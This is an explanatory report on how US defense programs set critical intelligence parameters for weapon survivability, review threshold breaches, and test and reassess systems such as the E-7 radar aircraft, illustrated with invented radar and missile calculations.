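The enemy's radar can detect a 1 m² target at 400 kilometers. The strike aircraft has a radar cross-section of 0.001 m². Detection range scales with the fourth root of cross-section, which is about 0.178 here, so the radar detects the aircraft at about 71 kilometers. The aircraft can release its weapon at 100 kilometers, about 29 kilometers outside that range.

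To find the CIP, the program works backward from the KPP. The radar would detect the aircraft at 100 kilometers if it could detect a 1 m² target at 100 ÷ 0.178, or about 562 kilometers, so the CIP is a range of 562 kilometers against a target of that size. Analysts can compare this figure with their estimates of the radar's range without repeating the calculation for the aircraft each time.

Suppose the enemy improves the radar's range by 3% a year. The range will breach the threshold after ln(562 ÷ 400) ÷ ln(1.03) years, or about 11.5 years. If an upgrade to the aircraft takes seven years, work has to start seven years before the breach, when the radar's range is 562 ÷ 1.03^7, or about 457 kilometers. The radar will reach that range in about four and a half years.

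The program now has two numbers. At the breach level, 562 kilometers, the aircraft can no longer meet its requirement against this radar. At the alert level, 457 kilometers, the program must start the upgrade to finish in time. The breach level depends on the aircraft and its mission, while the alert level also depends on how fast the enemy is improving and how long the upgrade takes. The public definitions describe only a breach level, so whoever prepares the forecast has to work out the alert level.

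If the radar improves by 6% a year instead, the breach comes in about 5.8 years, before a seven-year upgrade could be ready. The alert level would be 374 kilometers, which the radar has already passed.

| Yearly growth in radar range | Time until the breach | Alert level for a seven-year upgrade | When the radar reaches the alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11.5 years | 457 km | In 4.5 years |
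| 4% | 8.7 years | 427 km | In 1.7 years |
| 5% | 7.0 years | 400 km | Now |
| 6% | 5.8 years | 374 km | 1.2 years ago |

At 6% growth, even an upgrade that began today would arrive more than a year late. By then the radar would detect the aircraft at about 107 kilometers. The program might buy a slightly longer-range weapon as a stopgap, or plan a smaller upgrade that takes five years. Either would probably be cheaper than discovering the problem at the breach, when the full upgrade would still be seven years away.

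An alert level can also turn out to be too high if analysts underestimate the threat's growth rate. Suppose the program assumes 3% a year and plans to start the upgrade when the radar's range reaches 457 kilometers, but the true rate is 6%. The range reaches 457 kilometers in 2.3 years and passes the breach level three and a half years later, when the upgrade is only half finished. Analysts therefore have to recalculate the alert level whenever their estimate of the enemy's progress changes, even if the radar's range is still well below it.

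The opposite mistake wastes money. If the enemy's progress slowed to 1% a year just after the alert, the breach would be almost 21 years away, and the upgrade would be ready nearly 14 years before the aircraft needed it. Officials can reduce this cost by dividing the work into stages, for example by paying for a design at the alert level and buying the equipment only if the radar keeps improving.

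Changes to the aircraft also affect when a breach comes. If the aircraft leaves the factory with a radar cross-section of 0.002 m² instead of 0.001 m², the breach level falls from 562 to 473 kilometers. At 3% growth, the breach then comes in 5.7 years instead of 11.5, and an upgrade that takes seven years would be too late. This is a good reason for the purchasing command to keep refining CIPs as engineers learn how the real aircraft performs.

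### What a single threshold misses

Real radars seldom improve by a steady percentage each year. An enemy may use the same model for a decade and then replace it with one that has 50% more range. In the example, the range would jump from 400 to 600 kilometers, passing the alert and breach levels at once. To get a warning, analysts would have to track the new radar's development. Under the Space Force's wider definition, the program could set a CIP for an early sign of the new model, such as antenna tests.

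The enemy may also adopt a different kind of sensor. Aircraft that are hard to detect on most radars can be easier to detect on radars with much longer wavelengths. If the strike aircraft has a radar cross-section of 0.01 m² at those wavelengths, a radar with a range of 400 kilometers against a 1 m² target would detect it at about 126 kilometers. The aircraft would fail its requirement, even though the radar's 400-kilometer range is far below the CIP of 562 kilometers. A heat sensor has no radar range, so analysts could not compare it with the CIP.

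The U.S. Space Force tries to reduce such surprises by asking sponsors to identify emerging and disruptive technologies that would significantly degrade a requirement if an enemy fielded them. The list can include a heat sensor for which nobody can yet set a sensible threshold. But it contains only the technologies somebody thought of, and analysts still have to decide what evidence would show that one has become a real threat.

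A change in enemy tactics can make a threshold inadequate without any new equipment. If the enemy moves the radar 40 kilometers forward of the target, the strike aircraft will be 60 kilometers from the radar when it releases its weapon, within the 71 kilometers at which the radar can already detect it. The Department of the Air Force requires CIPs to take account of military doctrine, tactics, strategy and the way an enemy is likely to use a system. The program could add a CIP for the position of enemy radars, but analysts would then have to track where the enemy puts its equipment as well as how well it performs.

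Two systems can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. A heat sensor on a satellite might be too imprecise to guide a missile but good enough to aim the radar, which could then concentrate its energy on a small patch of sky. Under ideal conditions, detection range grows with the fourth root of the energy that reaches the target, so about four times as much energy would extend the range against the aircraft from 71 to 100 kilometers. Neither the satellite nor the radar would have passed a threshold of its own. The Air Force allows CIPs that describe a mix of forces, but writing one for every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten enemy systems form 45 pairs, and some threats involve three or more systems. Simulating the whole enemy force is a better way to look for dangerous combinations, and the results can show which few deserve a CIP.

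Finally, nobody outside the enemy's forces knows the radar's exact range. Analysts estimate it from intercepted signals, photographs and knowledge of the enemy's technology. If they estimate 400 kilometers when the true range is 440, a breach they expect in 11.5 years will come in 8.3. The enemy may also run the radar below full power in peacetime, which would make estimates based on its signals too low.

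The public definitions do not explain how to treat this uncertainty. Suppose analysts think the radar's range is probably 540 kilometers but could be anywhere from 480 to 600. Their best estimate is below the CIP of 562 kilometers, but there is a substantial chance that a breach has already occurred. A program that waits for the best estimate to pass the CIP may wait too long, while one that declares a breach whenever the highest estimate passes it may often be wrong. One solution is to use the high estimate for the alert level, where a mistake wastes some early design work, and the best estimate for the breach level, where officials may have to change the weapon's requirements.

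## What happens when a threat passes its threshold

Suppose an enemy flight test convinces analysts that a new missile can reach 410 kilometers, past the 400-kilometer critical intelligence parameter (CIP) for the imaginary radar aircraft. The officials responsible for requirements now have to decide whether the aircraft the service originally asked for is still worth having. Meanwhile, the officials buying it have to work out what the program can change and how to pay for the changes.

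### The breach review in the 2018 manual

The 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, which a new edition replaced in October 2021, set out a review procedure for the requirements officials. The service intelligence center supporting the program started the review and notified the program office and the head of J-8, the Joint Staff directorate that ran the requirements process. J-8 then alerted the relevant Functional Capability Board, one of several panels that each looked after a portfolio of military capabilities for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC). The sponsor, the organization that had proposed the aircraft's requirements, also received written notice.

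The board first checked whether the same missile endangered other weapons in its portfolio. Suppose a tanker program had set no CIP for air-to-air missiles, although its aircraft refuel fighters 380 kilometers behind the front. The intelligence center would have had no tanker threshold to check, but the board might still notice the danger. Later discussions also had to cover programs in other portfolios. If a new requirement for the radar aircraft meant changing other systems too, the JROC could record the agreed changes in one memorandum, so each program didn't need a separate round of reviews.

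The board and the sponsor next considered whether to change the aircraft's performance requirements. They had to consider the military tasks the aircraft supported and the other systems that relied on it. For example, moving the patrol line back might protect the crew but leave fighter pilots at the front without warning of enemy aircraft.

If they agreed on a change, the sponsor rewrote the requirements document and submitted it for revalidation, the formal renewal of its approval. Any change to a key performance parameter made the document invalid for later steps until it was revalidated, so a program could not quietly adopt an easier target. If no change to the requirements would solve the problem, the officials who had approved them reconsidered the risk of continuing and looked at alternatives, such as satellites.

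When the JROC revalidated a requirement, it also adopted a plan to deal with the threat or set a new threshold for the next review. Otherwise, it could tell the sponsor and the board to look for another solution, or recommend termination and rescind its original approval. Rescinding the approval left the program without a valid requirement but did not cancel the contract. Under the manual, a requirements document with no validation memorandum attached was only a draft, and officials could not use it for the next steps in buying the weapon.

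All this had to happen within 75 calendar days of the written notice. That is quick for a department whose major programs take an average of 12 years to make a first delivery, but the deadline covered only the decision, and new jamming equipment might still take seven years to arrive. The review procedure did not restrict use of the aircraft in the meantime, so commanders had to decide for themselves whether to keep flying it near the front.

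A sponsor who thought a review unnecessary could ask for a waiver. The board examined the sponsor's reasons and made a recommendation to a deputy director in J-8, who decided. The sponsor could appeal a refusal to the head of J-8. If the appeal failed, the board had to start its review within 30 days. The waiver rules did not stop the 75-day clock, so if an appeal failed on day 30, the board could start as late as day 60 and have only 15 days for the review. The rules also gave no separate role to the intelligence center that had reported the breach, although its analysts would know best whether the sponsor was underestimating the missile.

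Officials filed approved waivers and review results in the requirements system's database, so a later investigator with the right clearance could see who had decided that the missile did not matter, and why.

The JROC could also order a review without a breach. This partly made up for the limits of a single threshold, since the council could act on a new heat sensor even if no CIP mentioned one. However, a service that approved its own requirements did not have to adopt similar procedures. This exception became more important with the 2018 edition, which ended the automatic referral of every category I program to the JROC. The council would instead concentrate on requirements that affected several services, whatever the weapon cost.

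Officials used the same basic procedure when a program exceeded its limits on cost, schedule or quantity, and when classified information about a weapon leaked. A leak can have the same effect as a new enemy weapon. If a spy steals the frequencies that the radar aircraft uses, the enemy may be able to jam the radar with equipment it already owns. The manual's possible remedies for leaks included new tactics, training and organization, as well as changes to requirements and CIPs.

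### The breach review after 2025

The Department of War's August 2025 memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, ordered the replacement of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the 2018 manual was part of. It gave the military departments 90 days to begin reviewing their own requirements processes to get faster results and make more use of experiments. It also directed the under secretary responsible for acquisition to remove references to JCIDS from the department's acquisition policies.

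Separately, the House Armed Services Committee proposed turning the JROC into a Joint Requirements Council. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), the council would stop validating "highly specific capability documents" and instead evaluate evolving threats and the force's future needs. Its senior officers would have spent more time on the threat in general and less on whether one aircraft's requirements still matched it.

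The Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS on January 15, 2026, but the acquisition rules took longer to update. By April, the Defense Acquisition University had still not listed a new edition of the instruction on major programs, and the existing edition refers officials to the JCIDS manual.

The manual for the new process, dated August 5, 2026, keeps both CIPs and breach reviews. The program's sponsor now sends the notice of a breach, in coordination with an intelligence center. The sponsor knows better than the center how the service plans to use the aircraft, so it can explain at once whether the extra 10 kilometers matter. But a notice may lead to awkward questions about the sponsor's own program, so the sponsor has a reason to dispute the estimate or wait for more evidence. How well this works will depend on what an intelligence center can do when a sponsor disagrees with it.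 In the Air Force and the Space Force, the intelligence centers also have their own duty to warn programs, so a sponsor there would find it hard to claim ignorance.

The JROC has also moved from validating requirements to making recommendations. Under the 2018 manual it could withhold revalidation, leaving the program without the approved document it needed for its next steps. Now a service can reject the JROC's recommendation, though this may be uncomfortable when the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has signed it. Since 2020, Instruction 5000.86 had already described the Chairman's role in a breach as reviewing it and recommending responses to the sponsor, so the change is smaller than it looks in that respect. The services also control most of the money for a solution, so even under the old system the JROC could reject a weak plan more easily than it could make a service pay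 for a better one.

### The Configuration Steering Board

Under Instruction 5000.86, the manager of a program that suffers a CIP breach must separately convene the program's Configuration Steering Board to discuss what to do. The board is a group of senior officials who control changes to a weapon's requirements and design. The acquisition executive of the military department or agency chairs it, under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.85* (2020), the instruction on major weapons programs.

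The department created these boards in 2007 to limit changes to programs, not to respond to enemy threats. GAO's *DOD Can Improve Its Management of Configuration Steering Boards* (2011) recounts that auditors had found that changing requirements contributed to delays and higher costs, and that in 2008 Congress required annual meetings for the military departments' major programs. A program manager who asks for jamming equipment after a breach is therefore asking a board created to turn down expensive additions.

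The board's rules still reflect that purpose. Its members consider removing features from a weapon as well as adding them, and they do not normally approve a change that raises costs unless somebody has identified the money and dealt with the effect on the schedule. This stops programs from promising upgrades they can't afford, but a sound proposal can fail because the breach came at the wrong point in the budget cycle. A program that funded its upgrade before the breach, as the department intends, will already have the money when the board meets.

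The board must also meet at least once a year for each of the largest programs to review changes in requirements, CIPs and design that could affect cost or schedule. This applies to weapons in service as well as those in development and production, so a radar aircraft that passed its last milestone ten years ago should still have an annual meeting where someone can raise a change in the enemy's missiles.

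The acquisition executive can cancel the annual meeting by declaring in writing that the requirements have not changed and that no adversary has advanced against a CIP in the past year. Any advance counts, even one that does not breach the threshold. If the longest enemy missile range grew from 350 to 370 kilometers, the executive could not properly sign, even though the threshold is 400. But an executive may sign in good faith after a year in which the intelligence center had too few staff to look for advances.

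The JROC and the steering board can reach different conclusions. The council may want the aircraft to operate from farther away, while the board finds that the program cannot pay for a stronger radar. Under the department's rules, the board can propose changes to requirements, but the officials in charge of those requirements must approve the changes. This prevents a program from lowering its own requirements to fit its budget, but it can also delay a decision if each body waits for the other.

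### Choosing a response

The radar aircraft must track targets from 400 kilometers away. If commanders move its patrol line from 400 to 450 kilometers behind the front, the 410-kilometer missile can no longer reach the aircraft, but the aircraft can no longer track targets in the last 50 kilometers before the front. This tactic costs little and takes effect immediately. Whether it is good enough depends on what happens in that strip and whether another radar can cover it.

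A radar upgrade could restore the lost view. The energy a radar must transmit rises with the fourth power of range, so seeing the same target from 450 kilometers instead of 400 takes about 1.6 times as much, if nothing else about the radar changes. A stronger radar may need more electrical power and cooling than the aircraft can supply. Jamming equipment would avoid that problem, but engineers would have to be confident that it worked against a missile they might never have examined.

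Commanders could also restrict the aircraft's role. It might still guard the homeland or fly against countries that lack the new missile. The service would keep some value from its spending, but it would need another way to do the original job. Without one, commanders may come under pressure in a crisis to ignore the restriction.

Accepting the risk can be reasonable too, because an aircraft within a missile's maximum range may still be able to escape by flying away. Suppose the enemy fires a missile with a range of 410 kilometers from the front line at an aircraft 400 kilometers away. The missile averages 4,000 kilometers an hour, and the aircraft can retreat at 800. The missile can fly for just over six minutes. The aircraft needs only 45 seconds of straight flight to move the extra 10 kilometers, so its crew has more than five minutes to detect the launch and turn around. This margin shrinks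 quickly as the missile's range grows.

| Missile range | Missile's flight time | Time the aircraft needs to get out of reach | Time left to detect the launch and turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 km | 6.2 min | 0.8 min | 5.4 min |
| 450 km | 6.8 min | 3.8 min | 3.0 min |
| 480 km | 7.2 min | 6.0 min | 1.2 min |
| 500 km | 7.5 min | 7.5 min | None |

These speeds are invented, and a real analysis would include altitude, the missile's path and the chance that the crew never sees the launch. But the calculation shows how officials might justify a new threshold. If sensors and training allow crews to turn away within three minutes, officials could raise the CIP from 400 to 450 kilometers and explain what had changed. Raising it only because the missile had passed 400 would delay the next review without making anyone safer.

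Even if the aircraft escapes, it may lose sight of the targets it was supposed to track while it retreats. An enemy who fires a missile every hour could disrupt its work without ever hitting it. Survivability includes doing the mission as well as avoiding destruction, so officials who accept the risk need to count these interruptions too.

The most drastic response is to cancel the program. This makes more sense when the aircraft is still a design than when the service has already bought 30, because more of the money is unspent. But the service would still need radar coverage, and if the replacement will not arrive for ten years, a vulnerable aircraft may be better than none. Congress can also refuse to let the department end a program, as it did with the E-7.

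### Should a breach require a fix?

A breach forces officials to hold a review, but for good reasons they may finish it without changing the weapon. A threshold is a simplified warning, and the 410-kilometer missile might turn out to be inaccurate, scarce or easy to evade. A rule that required a change after every breach would make the program spend money countering it anyway. The best solution may also lie outside the program, for example if fighters can destroy the aircraft that carry the missile. A rule that required every program to repair its own breach would favor expensive changes to the radar aircraft over cheaper changes elsewhere.

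Automatic fixes would also affect how people write CIPs. If sponsors had to pay for an upgrade after each breach, they would have a strong reason to propose fewer thresholds, set them higher or word them so vaguely that no enemy could clearly pass them. When a breach brings only a review, sponsors can be more honest about what would endanger their weapon.

One argument against this much discretion is that the people deciding whether the breach matters may also have to find money for a fix, defend the program's schedule or explain why they chose the design. If they are wrong, the aircraft's crew will bear the consequences. A sponsor can make each delay sound sensible by saying that the missile has flown only once, that the enemy owns only a dozen, or that the next upgrade will deal with it. After several such delays, the aircraft may face a threat that nobody would have accepted at the start.

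The rules for cost overruns show that the government can make a review harder to ignore. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a major program has a "significant" breach when its unit cost grows 15% above its current baseline or 30% above its original one. The sponsor must then notify Congress within 45 days of the report that establishes the breach. If the cost grows 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original, the breach is "critical", and officials must review the program in detail for possible termination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual did not require anyone to tell Congress about a CIP breach, so a program could face more outside scrutiny for a 25% cost overrun than for becoming vulnerable to a new missile.

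Cost is easier to treat this way because accountants can measure it and officials can discuss most of it in public. Intelligence estimates are uncertain, and a public notice of a breach could reveal to an enemy which of its missiles worries the United States most. Congress could still scrutinize breaches if the department reported them to the committees that already handle classified programs.

Requiring an upgrade after every breach would probably be a mistake, but officials could still have to do more than hold a meeting. For example, they could restrict the most dangerous missions until the review ends, name the person who accepts any remaining risk, and set a date to revisit the decision. These steps would not commit the service to buying new equipment, but they would make it harder for a temporary decision to accept the risk to last for the rest of the aircraft's life.

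## How survivability claims are tested and revised

When a new missile passes a threshold, officials need to know how much more often it would bring down the aircraft. Most of the answer depends on two probabilities: the chance that an enemy weapon hits the aircraft, and the chance that a hit destroys it. Engineers call these susceptibility and vulnerability, and combine them in a standard formula:

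P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(kill given hit)

Suppose each enemy attack on the imaginary radar aircraft has a 0.2 chance of hitting it, and each hit has a 0.3 chance of destroying it. Each attack has a 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06, chance of destroying the aircraft, so the aircraft has a 0.94 chance of surviving it. Its chance of surviving ten attacks is 0.94^10, or about 0.54.

If a new missile doubles the chance of a hit to 0.4, the aircraft's chance of surviving a single attack falls from 0.94 to 0.88. Its chance of surviving a campaign of ten attacks falls by about half, to 0.28, even though the aircraft has not changed. A review board that saw only the single-attack figures might think the new missile was a minor problem.

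Engineers could offset the effect of the new missile by halving the chance that a hit destroys the aircraft, from 0.3 to 0.15. That is difficult once an aircraft is in service, because it may mean moving fuel lines or duplicating controls. Commanders could instead fly fewer missions. If the aircraft faced five attacks instead of ten, its chance of surviving them all would be about 0.53, close to the original figure, but it would accomplish much less.

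The chance of a hit is the product of the probabilities of several steps. If the enemy detects the aircraft with probability 0.8, manages to fire at a detected aircraft with probability 0.5, and hits with half the missiles it fires, the chance of a hit is 0.2. Now suppose better communications raise the probability of firing to 0.8, and a better seeker raises the probability that a fired missile hits to 0.625. These two moderate improvements double the chance of a hit to 0.4, but a critical intelligence parameter (CIP) for missile range would not reflect either of them.

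Separating the two probabilities also shows which evidence a new threat makes obsolete.

| Change on the enemy's side | Probability it mainly affects | Evidence that needs another look |
|---|---|---|
| A radar that sees the aircraft from farther away | Chance of a hit | Measurements of how visible the aircraft is |
| A missile seeker that resists jamming | Chance of a hit | Tests of the aircraft's jamming equipment |
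| A heavier warhead | Chance that a hit destroys the aircraft | Tests of damage to the aircraft |
| Several missiles in each attack | Both | Simulations of the whole attack |

The formula's calculation for ten attacks assumes that the attacks are independent and equally dangerous, but an enemy may learn from the first few. The formula also counts an aircraft as a survivor if it lands safely, even if it then needs two months of repairs and may miss the rest of the war. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Instruction 5000.98, 2024) therefore includes recovery from an attack and injuries to the crew in its definition of survivability.

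### Live fire and operational tests

Live fire tests mainly measure what happens after a hit. Congress made them mandatory in 1986, and the requirement is now in section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It covers major systems with features that protect their users in combat. Such a system may not go beyond its first small production run until the department has completed realistic survivability tests and reported the results to Congress.

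The law counts a test as realistic only if testers fire munitions that the system is likely to meet in combat, or similar ones, at a system loaded with all the dangerous materials it would normally carry, including fuel and explosives. The load matters because a tank with no fuel or ammunition on board might survive a hit that would burn out a loaded one. Testers must focus mainly on casualties among the system's users, but must give equal consideration to how easily an enemy could attack the system and how well it fights.

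The tests must also come early enough for engineers to correct the design before full production, so testers start with parts. They can fire fragments into a fuel tank or a section of wing years before anyone has built a complete aircraft, when engineers can still move a fuel line by changing a drawing. Testers later work up to the whole system.

The Secretary of Defense may waive the full-scale test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The secretary must certify this to Congress and explain how the department will evaluate survivability instead. For the radar aircraft, testers might fire at separate components and combine the results with design analysis, simulations and data from past wars. This would save an aircraft worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but might miss damage that spreads between parts, such as a fuel fire that burns through control wiring. The president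 may suspend the law during war or mobilization. Survivability matters most then, but waiting for tests could leave troops with an older and more vulnerable weapon.

Operational tests provide much of the evidence about the chance that a system will be hit. They put trained military crews into realistic combat conditions and measure whether the crews can do their mission. Each service has an independent test agency that reports to the service chief instead of the program manager. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations, so a factory expert can't keep an unreliable radar working during a test if no such expert would be there in war.

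Before there is an aircraft to fly, testers examine designs and early data for problems that could make it ineffective. They later fly prototypes, and before full-rate production they run the initial operational test with aircraft built like the ones the service will buy. If the program is on the oversight list of the Pentagon's independent test authority, DOT&E, testing cannot begin until DOT&E approves the plan. DOT&E and the service's test agency then analyze the results separately, so a service that wants a favorable result cannot control the only analysis.

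To test a crewed aircraft without firing a live missile at it, testers can track it with real or imitation enemy radars, record how its crew and jamming equipment respond, and calculate where a missile would have gone. The Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (Manual 5000.99, 2024) requires a report on the probability of a hit, the likely hit locations, the miss distances, and the uncertainty in these figures. The hit locations connect these tests to live fire testing, because if a missile usually strikes near the engines, testers need live fire results for the engines more than for the tail.

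The uncertainty can be large because flight tests are expensive and programs run few of them. Suppose testers stage ten attacks on an aircraft and calculate that two would have hit. They would estimate a hit probability of 0.2. But an aircraft with a true hit probability of 0.4 would still take two or fewer hits in about one in six such tests. With 50 staged attacks, a hit rate that low (ten or fewer hits) would occur well under 1% of the time. Few programs can afford 50 realistic flights against every important threat, so testers also use simulations and data from earlier tests.

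The tests also do not cover every enemy weapon. Testers must represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, based on validated intelligence. This is a sensible way to use limited test flights, but a threat that nobody considered likely or dangerous when the team wrote the plan may get none.

### Retesting when the threat changes

As amended through 2021, section 4172 requires new survivability tests when the department plans an upgrade that is likely to affect a system's survivability significantly, but not when the threat changes. For example, the Air Force would probably have to test the radar aircraft again before moving the fuel tanks across the whole fleet. The law would not require a test if an enemy doubled the weight of its warheads, although the effect on the crew might be worse.

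The department's own rules partly fill this gap. In December 2024, DOT&E issued a new instruction and five manuals on testing. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* attributes them to the pace of technological, operational and geopolitical change. Under Instruction 5000.98, live fire testing continues while a weapon is in service. Follow-on operational tests evaluate any change in survivability caused by new threats, new missions, modifications or declining performance. The instruction calls for more dynamic testing where threats evolve quickly, as they do in cyberwarfare and jamming.

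Manual 5000.99 requires each program to plan how it will re-evaluate survivability in service as the weapon and its threats change. The test team must also keep its mission-based risk assessment up to date. For this assessment, the team identifies the functions a mission depends on, works out how an enemy could disable them, and recommends tests or fixes. For example, the radar aircraft's team might find that a new jammer threatens the data link that carries targets to fighter pilots, and recommend testing the link alone. Updating the assessment costs much less than a flight test and can show whether one is necessary.

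The manual also requires program managers to keep test equipment, digital copies of the weapon and records of its configuration available for testing throughout the weapon's service life. Without the records, a team testing a 20-year-old aircraft against a new missile might first have to find out how mechanics had modified the aircraft.

Program managers must also work with testers to set "trigger criteria", the conditions for reevaluating a weapon. Instruction 5000.98 gives the passage of time and a substantial change in the operating environment as examples, and says that clear, quantifiable criteria lead to better use of resources. The radar aircraft's criteria might require a new survivability estimate every two years, or whenever analysts raise their estimate of enemy missile range by 10%.

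One way to choose a trigger is to work backward from an acceptable risk. Suppose the Air Force wants the radar aircraft to have at least an even chance of surviving ten attacks. Its chance of surviving each attack must then be at least 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933, so its chance of being lost can be at most 0.067. If a hit has a 0.3 chance of destroying the aircraft, the chance of a hit can be no higher than 0.067 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.22. The original figure was 0.2, so a rise of only 12% in the enemy's chance of a hit would reach that limit. The manual supports this kind of calculation, since it calls for testers to find the conditions under which a weapon can still operate "at a stated likelihood of success".

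These rules suit a changing threat much better than the statute does, but they leave a lot to the program's discretion. The instruction sets no maximum interval between evaluations, and its examples of triggers do not include a CIP breach. A program manager who sets weak criteria may go years without new evidence. The exceptions to follow-on operational testing also include programs that use the faster middle tier of acquisition, unless they transfer to another route. However, testers can learn of a new threat without the program manager, because Instruction 5000.86 directs DOT&E to review intelligence assessments of adversaries' advances and evaluate how they affect operational testing.

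A change in the threat does not always justify a full test. If a new missile has the same warhead as the old one, live fire results on the aircraft's fuel tanks still apply, and testers can concentrate on whether the aircraft can avoid or jam the missile. They might first recalculate the chance of a hit using the missile's new range, then run a simulation if the result is close to the limit, and run a flight test only if the simulation leaves serious doubt. This saves money, but if the early calculations underestimate the missile, nobody may order the flight test that would expose the mistake.

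### How testers imitate an enemy weapon

Testers rarely have the actual enemy weapon to test against. The Pentagon acquires some foreign equipment and tests against it directly, or takes it apart to build copies. For other threats, testers use a threat representation, which may be a radar transmitter that behaves like the enemy's, a laboratory device that feeds false signals to an aircraft's sensors, or a computer simulation.

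Errors in a threat representation carry over into the survivability estimate. Suppose the imitation missile is easier to jam than the real one, so testers measure a 0.2 chance of a hit when the true figure is 0.25. They will report a 0.54 chance of surviving ten attacks, although the true chance is about 0.46. More flights against the same imitation would increase their confidence in the estimate without correcting the error.

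Instruction 5000.86 therefore requires threat representations in operational tests to have validation and accreditation. For a simulation, Instruction 5000.98 sets out the process in three steps:

1. Verification checks that the simulation matches its developer's specification. If the specification gives the missile a range of 410 kilometers, the simulated missile should fly that far.
2. Validation compares the simulation with the real world for its intended use. Analysts might compare simulated flights with radar tracks of the enemy's own missile tests.
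3. Accreditation is an official decision that the results are good enough for a particular purpose. A test agency might accept the simulation for attacks at high altitude but not for attacks near the ground, where it has no data.

Validating a simulation is different from the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA's) validation of a threat report. A threat report can give a missile's range correctly while a simulation based on it gets the missile's turning ability wrong.

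Testers must verify and validate a simulation, and estimate its uncertainty statistically, before it is accredited. They normally may not use its results in place of live data until it is accredited, although DOT&E can waive this requirement. The organization that runs the tests accredits its own tools. It knows best what the tests require, but it may be under pressure to accept an imperfect simulation when the alternative is to delay the program.

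Simulations of future weapons are harder to validate. Under the ten-year rule, the testers of a radar aircraft that enters service in 2038 need to simulate a missile from 2048, which the enemy may not have designed yet. They can check that the simulation agrees with the intelligence forecast and obeys the laws of physics, but they have no real missile to compare it with, so even a validated simulation can be no more reliable than the forecast.

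The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) links testers with the intelligence agencies. DOT&E and DIA set up this joint team of analysts, engineers and modelers in 2000. It develops models of enemy weapons, helps acquire foreign equipment, and oversees checks on threat representations. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, those checks assess the uncertainty in a representation compared with the weapon US forces would meet in combat.

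| TETRA's work in fiscal 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Threat validation efforts for joint and service programs, including the F-35 fighter and B-21 bomber | 14 |
| Finished models of radio-frequency threats | 10 |
| Finished models of infrared and electro-optical threats | 10 |
| Detailed models that react to the system under test, as an enemy weapon would | More than 50 |
| New threat emulators and related systems for test sites, delivered with DOT&E | 30 |

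TETRA also keeps a database that covers more than 2,000 threat representations, targets, simulations and pieces of foreign equipment, and about 3,380 threats. A test team can search it for a suitable stand-in before paying for a new one. The totals don't show how many of the threats have a good representation, because several entries may cover the same missile while another missile has none. DOT&E counts the models that TETRA finished but publishes no figures on how closely they match the real weapons.

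The team also works on the threat reports. In fiscal 2025 it reviewed the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report for the Missile Defense System, identified emerging threats to include, and passed DOT&E's concerns to the author. In another program's VOLT report, it checked whether the cyber threats were current and looked for weaknesses that new technologies might introduce. Testers may notice gaps that an analyst would miss, because they have to turn each threat into something they can use in a test.

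Because testers and intelligence agencies work closely together, they can share a mistake. If DIA underestimates a missile's seeker, the program's threat report may contain the low estimate, engineers may design jamming equipment to match it, and testers may build an imitation missile around it. The aircraft would then pass its tests because everyone had used the same wrong estimate. Captured or purchased enemy equipment is valuable partly because it can reveal such errors. TETRA listed DOT&E's top 50 priorities for foreign equipment for fiscal 2026.

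Some threats are hard to represent even with good intelligence. TETRA is developing a model of one anti-satellite threat because security, safety and policy prevent a full live test. It is also building models of electronic warfare systems that use AI to adapt during a fight. An adaptive jammer might be more effective in its tenth attack than in its first, and testers would miss this improvement if they reset their imitation jammer before every flight.

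### The reassessment of the E-7 radar aircraft

Officials publicly questioned the survivability of the E-7 Wedgetail, which the Pentagon tried to cancel in 2025 and later revived. The Air Force selected it in 2022 to replace the E-3 and planned to buy 26, according to FlightGlobal. Air Force leaders publicly argued that the E-7 would improve on the E-3 while the mission gradually moved to satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon May Abandon Wedgetail Buy in Favor of Navy's Hawkeye, Satellites* reports that the E-7 is better than the E-3 at watching several targets at once and more resistant to jamming.

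Those advantages are relative to the E-3, so they are little evidence of whether the E-7 can survive against modern missiles. If enemy missiles gain enough range, both aircraft may become too vulnerable to fly near the front, even though the E-7 is still better.

In June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a congressional committee that the Pentagon had to make hard decisions about weapons that would not survive on a modern battlefield or would give no advantage in a future war. FlightGlobal reports that he cited the E-7 as an example and based his argument on China's military build-up and the war in Ukraine. The next day, he told senators that the aircraft was late, more expensive and "gold-plated". Officials also worried that the E-7, which is based on an airliner, would be vulnerable to attack.

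The evidence for a new threat assessment is thin. China's build-up and the war in Ukraine are too broad to show the public which missile had become more dangerous, by how much, or when. Officials also reached their judgment before they could test the American version in operational conditions, because the contract called for the two prototypes in fiscal 2028. They may have had a classified assessment that justified the decision.

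The proposed replacement weakens the claim that survivability was decisive. The Pentagon planned to buy five more E-2D Hawkeyes, a Navy radar aircraft, before relying on satellites. TWZ's *Pentagon's Mindset On E-7 Radar Aircraft It Tried To Axe* points out that the E-2D raised the same questions about survivability and is less capable. A concern about missiles alone would not explain that choice. The choice is still defensible if the Hawkeyes were only a stopgap, because the Air Force would accept the danger for fewer years and on fewer new aircraft.

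Cost was clearly important, since officials cited a 23% increase in the price of each aircraft. For a program with an established cost baseline, that would be close to the 25% growth that requires a termination review under the Nunn-McCurdy law. The comparison is rough because the E-7 still had no budget baseline in 2026. The Pentagon also wanted to fund satellites that could do the E-7's job of tracking aircraft, and canceling the E-7 would have helped pay for them.

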